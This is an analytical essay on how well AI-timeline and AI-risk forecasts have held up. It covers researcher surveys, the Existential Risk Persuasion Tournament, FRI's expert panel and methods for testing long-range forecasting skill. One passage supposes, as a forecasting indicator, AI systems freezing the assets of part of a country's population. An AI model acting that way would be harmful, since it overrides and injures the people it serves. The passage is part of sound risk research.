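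Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The 2012 study therefore can't show whether AI researchers know more than other people about when strong AI will arrive.

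AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that predictions that differ by a century or so can be a reasonable guide when taken together, even though many of them must be badly wrong. If half of a group says 2030 and the other half says 2130, at least half will miss by decades, but a reader who takes this as a 50% chance of AI by 2030 might still be well calibrated.

AI Impacts also notes that old and new predictions have similar distributions, apart from the very oldest, and treats this as weak evidence that forecasters aren't responding much to events. The evidence is weak because a forecaster can reasonably keep saying "about 20 years". Suppose someone believes that AI has a 4% chance of arriving each year. Their median is always 17 years away, so in 1990 they say 2007, and in 2007 they say 2024. Both forecasts look wrong afterwards, although each gave AI only a 50% chance of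 arriving by that date. Armstrong and Sotala's database contains dates, so a reader can't use it to tell this person from someone who was sure of 2007.

### What AI researchers expected

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace's team sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. Respondents gave either the years by which they would put the chance of an AI milestone at 10%, 50% and 90%, or their probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

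The average curve gave a 10% chance that by 2025 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That didn't happen, so the forecast scores 0.01, but we learn almost nothing about the forecasters when one event they gave a 10% chance doesn't happen. Narrower milestones are more useful, and the table adds two from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

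| Milestone | Survey | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | Reached by about then, at least for widely spoken languages |
| Write high-school essays | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Due next year |
| Work in retail | 2016 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Reached by 2026 |
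| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |

The last two are the largest misses. The Millennium Prize problems are famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was produced with AI in November 2026. The researchers' median forecast for this was 27 years, but it took three. If they had assumed the same chance every year, that median would have implied only a 7% chance within three years.

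These are only the clearest cases, and progress on physical tasks has been slower. The 2016 survey asked about folding laundry, for example, and seven years later the researchers still thought it was in the future. Judging whether a milestone has been met is also harder than it looks from the table. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, should it choose to, so a milestone can be met without anyone demonstrating it.

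Survey respondents answered separate questions about when AI would beat people at every task and when labour would be fully automated. Both forecast dates moved unevenly between surveys.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AI better at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of AI better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

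The median forecast for when AI will beat people at every task moved by one year between the first and second surveys, which were six years apart, and by 13 years between the second and third, which were one year apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third surveys. The third survey also covered six conferences instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. The way the question was asked had an effect larger than 13 years. In 2023, the median was 34 years away for people who gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away for people who gave years for fixed probabilities. This doesn't explain the change between surveys, because each survey gave the two versions equal weight.

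Over that same year, the forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so the typical wait shrank by somewhat more than 10%. The same proportional change would have brought the every-task date forward by about four or five years, which leaves the other eight or nine years unexplained. Perhaps researchers had specific evidence about each task but little about the distant date, so a general change of mood affected that date more.

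### A tournament with horizons up to 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people for forecasts over both short and very long horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described horizons of under three years, ten years, and 30 years or more. The final main deadlines were 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100.

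The tournament had four stages. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate, after which participants could change their forecasts again. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Because they could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting other participants' forecasts.

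The debate had little effect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people already worried about AI.

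On timelines, Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. The question defined this as one system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game in about 100 hours of play. Another question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists:

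| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so the last row carries little weight.

Some of the long-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that world output in some year would be more than 15% above its previous peak was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. A later deadline can't make an event less likely. If all 78 people had answered both questions consistently, their medians would have been consistent too, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves. The experts' medians had the same problem, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Short-range tournaments seldom reveal such mistakes, because their questions rarely cover the same event with deadlines decades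 apart.

### Scoring the near-term questions

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the largest AI surprises were on three benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025.

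| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results are scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts get 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

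The experts were less wrong than the other group. If the four results were independent tests, they would multiply the odds that the experts are the more trustworthy group by about 65. But related AI questions amount to only a few independent tests, so it is more realistic to count the four results as a single result of average strength, which multiplies the odds by a little under 3.

The same groups' forecasts about climate technology suggest that the experts weren't more accurate on AI simply because they were better informed. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both subjects the superforecasters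 expected less progress than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

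Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress over shorter horizons. Sarma and colleagues describe contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 on benchmarks such as MATH. Progress far exceeded what most forecasters had thought likely. Superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated it most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

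Metaculus also had earlier AI timelines than the superforecasters. When the 2022 tournament closed, Metaculus's median dates were 2028 for a weaker definition of general intelligence and 2040 for a stronger one. A crowd that expects fast progress will forecast both benchmarks and timelines well whenever progress is fast, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't necessarily support early timelines. The benchmark results can't show whether the crowd would also predict a slowdown.

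### Did accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

The institute checked whether people who did well on the near-term questions held different views about 2100. It split participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' estimates of existential risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range views are most credible.

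Short-range skill may still be useful at long range. The study compared participants' accuracy on near-term questions with their opinions about risk by 2100, which nobody can score yet. If skill carried over, we might expect the most accurate people to cluster around a particular level of risk. They didn't, but the test could easily have missed a modest tendency. Suppose 40% of the variation in near-term scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as about 0.13. Even with all 169 participants, the standard error would be about 0.08, so the result would often be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

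*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the lasting disagreement. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and who do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them.

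Karger and colleagues' account may be right, but honest disagreement about a threshold, such as the point when AI can do its own research, would produce the same pattern in the forecasts. Two people could predict the same benchmark scores for 2024 and 2030 even if one expects progress to speed up enormously once AI reaches that point and the other expects it to continue as before. Scoring their short-range forecasts couldn't show who was right. The overestimates of other people's views are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for the account.

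### A panel that repeats its questions

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

One of the panel's forecasts already has a partial result. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

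The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this result was already, with more than seven months left, within the range of the forecasts. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the growth that the median expert expected by December had appeared within three weeks. Any later model that added another 18 minutes would bring the result above the experts' median. But this is only one question, and a jump in a single model's score can look like a faster trend.

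The panel's long-range forecasts need careful reading. Its median date of 2050 for general intelligence is conditional on arrival before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an overall 50% chance is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

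Questions about what panelists will later conclude are easy to misread. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the panel, the blogger titotal explained how the institute had misreported one such question, and the institute corrected its report.

### Why current timelines are decades apart

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published much earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

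| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Institute's panel, experts, April–May 2026 | General intelligence | About 40% by 2050 |
| Institute's panel, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | General intelligence | About 40% by 2047 |
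| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 50% by 2060 |

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. Replacing AI researchers requires AI to master one occupation, while the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone for years. The panel's definition also limits the cost, and most of the panel has to agree that a system meets it. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas the panel's forecasters had to allow for one.

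But these differences can't explain the whole gap. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of them. The AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028, while the median panel expert gives the easier one only about 20% by 2039. Even if bringing the price down and convincing the panel took several years, the two would still disagree about how fast AI is improving.

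Some of that disagreement may arise because the panel answered about six months earlier, before METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues call that estimate the biggest reason for their new dates. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and it was only guessing when it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Because the new dates depend so heavily on one uncertain estimate, they could move back just as quickly.

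Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the new estimate, the median was February 2027. These runs are few and unusual, because such fast acceleration was very unlikely under the model.

### What revisions reveal

Changes in a forecast give a partial test of the forecaster before the outcome is known. A well-calibrated forecaster's future revisions should average zero, because someone who expects to be at 50% next year on average should already be saying 50%. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of advanced AI by 2040, and a report due next year is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. If an encouraging report would raise their forecast to 60%, a discouraging one has to lower it to 20%, so that the average stays at 40%.

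Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that a forecaster is updating too slowly. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. But revisions only have to average zero, so many small moves one way can be balanced by one large move the other way. For example, a forecaster who gives AI a 4% chance of arriving each year moves their median one year later every year it doesn't arrive, and makes a single large move earlier when it does. A long run of postponements can therefore be reasonable, but a long run of moves towards the present is harder to justify because the passing of time can't produce it.

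A median can also move a lot when beliefs change only a little. Someone who thinks there is a 55% chance of AI by 2030, and otherwise expects it around 2080, has a median no later than 2030. If the 55% falls to 45%, the median moves about 50 years later. The rule about averages applies exactly to the probability of AI by a fixed date, but only loosely to a median. The 13-year change in the researchers' median might therefore reflect a fairly small change in their beliefs, and their 10% date moved by only two years.

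When many forecasters move together, the cause may be one shared surprise. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that everyone it tracked who changed their timeline between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters were reading about the same AI models, so their moves are closer to a single coin flip than to many separate ones. If ten forecasters had each received independent news that was equally likely to move them either way, the chance of all ten moving in the same direction would have been 1 in 512.

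Later revisions can separate the two explanations. After one shared surprise, good forecasters revise once and their next revision could go either way, whereas slow forecasters keep revising in the same direction as they catch up. Steinhardt's superforecasters fit the slow pattern, since their forecasts were still too low after a year of feedback. The 2026 panel offers a weaker hint. Over nine months, the institute twice asked the same people to forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters, who had started lower, raised their average by 0.39 levels, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. Two surveys can't show whether the superforecasters were catching up or found the year's news more surprising.

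The panel compared the same people, which matters because a change in who answers can by itself move a group's average, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out. Grace's surveys drew new samples each time, so they show how opinion in the field changed but not how individuals revised their forecasts.

The individual forecasts in the visualization moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which looks more like overreaction than slow updating. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* for a fixed event and updates correctly, the squares of their revisions, including the last step to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Starting from 50%, the expected total is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70%, then 40%, 70% and 40% again has already reached 0.31 before learning the outcome. One such case could be bad luck, but a group of forecasters who regularly exceed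 their expected totals are reacting to noise. Checking this requires each forecaster to publish probabilities for the same date every time, but many publish only a median.

Large revisions can also be reasonable when made and still turn out wrong. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later explained that this was their most likely single year and their medians were somewhat later. During 2025, several of them moved their dates later. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that the speedup in progress from AI is about five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, the original scenario was slightly too slow on this measure, and the later revisions made the forecasts worse.

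### Which forecasts are coming due

The 2016 survey contains ten-year forecasts with probabilities, which most of the old technology forecasts lacked. About half of the respondents were asked how likely each milestone was to be feasible within ten years, a deadline that passed in mid-2026. At least 24 people answered about each of the 32 milestones. On average, the researchers gave 20 of the milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by then.

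Scoring the survey fairly would require using the probability for every milestone, not just counting how many of those 20 happened, and deciding in advance what counts as feasible. If the researchers gave the 20 likelier milestones an average of 65% and the other 12 an average of 30%, they expected about 17 of the 32 to happen, including three or four of the less likely ones. Even scored this way, the survey would be a small test because the milestones are related.

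Of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, any made by 2001 with a horizon of up to 25 years have now reached their dates too. A typical one from 2012 will reach its date between 2027 and 2037.

The 2022 tournament's next deadline is 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The institute plans to check whether people who were accurate by 2024 are still accurate then. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and AI experts gave 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by 9, while a "no" would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by less than 1.1.

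## Can long-range skill be tested without waiting decades?

The 2022 tournament's questions about 2050 will not be resolved for more than two decades, so researchers have looked for evidence they can collect sooner.

### Near-term indicators

An early event can be evidence about a distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of finding such events on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for a probability of extinction, then for earlier events that had a reasonable chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. They turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be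 if that event happened. Eleven experts did the same for a shortlist.

Among the questions due by 2030, both groups learned most from one about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Bayes' rule gives the effect on someone's forecast:

risk if the event happens = risk now × (chance of the event in futures that end in extinction / chance of the event overall)

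On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8%, and they thought the event would multiply it by 1.9. Suppose someone with those views gives the event a 20% chance (a figure invented for illustration). They must then give it a 38% chance in futures that end in extinction. If the event happens, their risk rises to 16.8% × 38/20 = 32%. If it doesn't, their risk falls to 16.8% × 62/80 = 13%.

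The superforecasters started at 0.25% and thought the event would multiply their risk estimate by 13.4, to 3.4%. The experts' estimate would go from 67 times the superforecasters' to less than 10 times, but the gap between them would widen from 17 to 29 percentage points.

McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by the share of a person's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. In the example above, that share is only about 4%, because the event probably won't happen and its absence changes little. The superforecasters' actual ratings were just as low. The best question due by 2030 would remove 3.6% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but they would still remove little uncertainty.

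The 38% is the weakest number in the calculation because it is itself a long-range judgment that nobody can score. The researchers suggest checking in 2030 whether people change their forecasts as they said they would, but that only tests consistency, since someone could update exactly as promised and still be wrong about what the event means.

An indicator is also more useful if it matters to both sides of a dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups, one of which put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The groups searched together for events by 2030 that would change their minds, but neither moved much during the study. According to the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the groups' best indicators mostly differed. The worried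 group cared most about research on aligning AI, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrated harm. One promising indicator was whether AI systems would develop certain dangerous abilities. A demonstration of these abilities would worry the sceptics more, and years of progress without one would worry the other group less, so either result could bring the groups closer.

The procedure these studies used for catastrophe would also work for AI timelines. One of the shortlisted questions, about revenue from deep learning by 2030, is close to a timeline indicator. The institute has also put the extinction question and four indicators in a public series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), so more people can record forecasts before the outcomes are known.

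Breaking a forecast into steps can reveal disagreements that the final number hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of being a nuclear power in ten years. One gives the country a 20% chance of surviving that long and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. Each year the country survived would have been evidence against the first person's view, long before the nuclear test in 2006. Two people who agree on an AI date may likewise disagree about both the trend and the threshold.

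### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will score in their lifetime. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed splitting people with strong records into separate teams and paying each person for forecasting close to the other team's median. The 2022 tournament rewarded its long-range forecasts in a similar way.

The researchers explain why this would produce honest forecasts with an example in which three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the others can win only by doing it too. The argument assumes that everyone who does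 the work reaches the same answer.

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes for accuracy, to compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, with lower values meaning more accurate forecasts.

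| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as accuracy prizes on the middle estimates and slightly worse across the whole range (p = 0.03). But the forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were also predicting a group more skilled than themselves. In a real long-range tournament, participants would be predicting their equals, and skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

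The bigger objection is that reciprocal scoring doesn't penalize errors that both teams share. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used it to estimate how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. The same forecasters' median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by late September that year. If each team's median was near 110,000, a forecaster who correctly predicted 317,000 would have earned a smaller bonus for it.

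The same thing could easily happen with AI timelines. Suppose two teams' predicted dates for artificial general intelligence share an error of about 10 years, and each team also has a separate error of about 2 years. Their dates will usually be within three years of each other, which looks like strong agreement, even though both are off by about a decade.

Karger and colleagues answer a related worry, that people will ignore something they know because the other team won't have heard of it. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help when everyone relies on the same source. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the method, notes that forecasters could agree about COVID-19 policies just because they had all found the best-known paper on them.

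The post also describes a reader's idea for a chain of prediction markets. To forecast whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100, a market would pay out in five years according to what people believe then. A new market would open every five years, and the last would pay out on the actual result. Traders wouldn't have to lock up their money for decades. People five years from now will know more than a second team does today, so they could correct some shared errors. But if everyone was still making the same mistake five years later, the early traders wouldn't lose money for it.

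### Tests on the past

Researchers could test long-range forecasting on events that have already happened, though this is still mostly a suggestion. They would describe a past situation without names or dates, ask people what followed over the next 25 years, and score the answers the same day. But if the description has enough detail for an expert to use, a well-read person may recognise the country, and removing that detail would make it impossible to measure what expertise adds.

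A language model trained only on text from before a certain date can be tested on later events without disguising them. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained one, called Talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1931. Their report, *Introducing talkie*, measures the model's "surprise" at short descriptions of historical events, meaning how improbable it rates the wording. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Talkie's explicit forecasts are not encouraging. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

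The surprise measurements don't show how forecasting accuracy changes over time. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the events came from the New York Times's "On This Day" feature, so editors had picked them for being notable. They also weren't compared with events that didn't happen. If a model's surprise is the same for all events after 1960, it may be unable to predict any of them. A better test would pair each real event with an equally plausible invented one and count how often the model's surprise is lower for the real one. That would give an AUC for each decade.

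Changes in language also make such tests harder to interpret. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. Talkie needs 41% more bits to encode each byte of the later text, and the paper's own 1913 model needs 30% more. But Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a 2023 cutoff, needs 42% more, even though its later text can be at most about three years newer. So the increase must depend heavily on something besides distance in time, perhaps the kind of text in each sample.

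Families of models with different cutoffs are more promising. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models limited to text from before 1918, lists several, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask the 1999, 2009 and 2019 versions of ChronoGPT the same questions about 2024, which would give horizons of 25, 15 and 5 years. The tournament curves and Open Philanthropy's grant data don't allow this comparison over decades.

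The results would be worthless if later knowledge had leaked into the training text, for example through a misdated book or a modern introduction to an old novel. Even a small leak can look like forecasting skill. Suppose a model has no information about the next 25 years and answers 50% to 100 questions, half of which resolve yes, for a Brier score of 0.25. If leaked text gives it the right answers to just ten of them, its Brier score improves to 0.225. That is a skill score of 0.10, close to the real skill score of 0.12 that Tetlock's border forecasters had at 25 years.

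The questions can also leak information. Asking a model trained only on text up to 1930 when jet airliners will cross the Atlantic reveals which invention to consider. To avoid this, researchers would have to use questions that people were asking in 1930.

A date-limited model's failure is weak evidence about human foresight, because these models are small and understand much less than the experts of their time did. Success would be more informative, because if a model trained only on data from 1999 or earlier beat the base rate on questions about 2024, the clues must have been available in 1999, whether or not anyone had put them together.

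### Can today's AI forecasters settle it?

On short-range questions, AI forecasters are now nearly as good as professional superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* rates both on a rough scale based on Metaculus results, where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI systems score about 30, superforecasters about 35, and the best human team 40 to 50.

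These scores come mostly from geopolitical questions with near deadlines, so they have the same limits as the human record. An AI system that matches superforecasters over a few months has not demonstrated any more skill at forecasting 2050 than they have. Researchers also can't test today's best systems on the last few decades, because the systems' training data includes what happened.

The post argues that AI might eventually do better on long-range questions than on many short-range ones. Sports leagues work hard to keep matches unpredictable, but whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend on facts about AI and economics that a clever enough forecaster could work out. That seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on laws and business decisions that nobody has made yet. The argument also concerns forecasters far better than any that exist, so it gives no reason to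 trust current ones on questions decades away.

### Simulated worlds

Real history runs only once, so it can't show how likely something like a nuclear war was. Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing forecasters on simulations of complex systems such as battlefields and financial markets, where researchers can find the true probabilities by running the simulation many times.

Suppose a simulated world is run 10,000 times from the same starting state, and war breaks out within 25 years in 300 of the runs. Two forecasters who see only the starting state put the chance of war at 5% and 20%. After a single run that happened to end in war, the second would look better, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.90. Over all the runs, the first does better, averaging 0.03 against 0.06. Simulated decades take minutes, so forecasters could also practise and get feedback that they can't get in the real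 world at this range.

Karger and colleagues report some encouraging evidence from earlier tournaments, in which superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated when predicting outcomes in simulated social systems. But a forecaster may do well in a simulation by working out its rules, and the real world has no designer whose habits one can learn. The problem is worse for AI, because somebody would have to decide how much computing power the simulated machines need before they can do AI research, and real forecasters disagree about that threshold.

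### A new 25-year tournament

The most straightforward test is to run a new long-range study with better questions. Tetlock and colleagues propose repeating the nuclear and border study over 2024–2049, and they expect the checklists for non-specialists to help more on nuclear weapons than on borders. They also want to replace the old ten-point steps with questions about whether an event will ever happen and, if so, the dates by which it is 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened. AI timelines usually use this format already.

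Choosing questions that are neither too easy nor too hard itself requires forecasting. The proposed solution is for sceptics and optimists about long-range forecasting to take turns nominating questions they think the other side will get wrong.

Tetlock and colleagues add rules to stop either side from explaining away the result:

- Each side must be able to state the other's case to the other's satisfaction.
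- Both must agree in advance which complaints about the study they will give up.
- Both must publish their bets on the specialists' lead, and say how far each possible result would change their minds.

For example, sceptics might give a 10% chance that specialists' advantage beyond 25 years will exceed 0.3 standard deviations, and optimists 50%. A larger advantage would multiply the odds in the optimists' favour by 5, and a smaller one would multiply them in the sceptics' favour by 1.8. Reviewers would then grade each side on how readily it dismisses unwelcome results and on whether its ideas lead to new discoveries. The researchers admit that these grades are partly subjective. Specialists will also look better if they are compared with poorly informed people rather than the educated non-specialists in the original study.

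### Which method could help soonest?

The table lists the methods from fastest to slowest. The times and the ranking in the third column are rough judgments. A rank of 1 means the result would bear most directly on AI timelines.

| Method | Time to first useful results | Bearing on AI timelines | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Weeks | 6 | Skilled people who agree are usually right |
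| Simulated worlds | Months | 5 | The simulation changes over time as the real world does |
| Disguised history | Months | 4 | People don't recognise the case |
| Date-limited language models | About a year | 3 | No later knowledge leaks in, and the model is good enough to use the clues it has |
| Near-term indicators | One to four years | 1 | Forecasters are right about what each indicator means |
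| New tournament | Five years, and 25 for the full result | 2 | Skill on its questions carries over to AI |

Reciprocal scoring ranks last on relevance because it produces forecasts without testing them, although organisers could use it on AI questions now. The tournament would rank first if it included AI milestones, but a forecaster who expects superhuman AI in 2027 will be proved right or wrong long before the tournament ends.

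Near-term indicators are the best way to find out which AI timeline is on track, but they can't show whether people are generally any good at forecasting 25 years ahead. Date-limited models look like the best way to test that, since within about a year they could produce real scores at horizons of 10 to 30 years. The most relevant trial would ask them about technologies that people were already discussing at the cutoff date, including those that never arrived.
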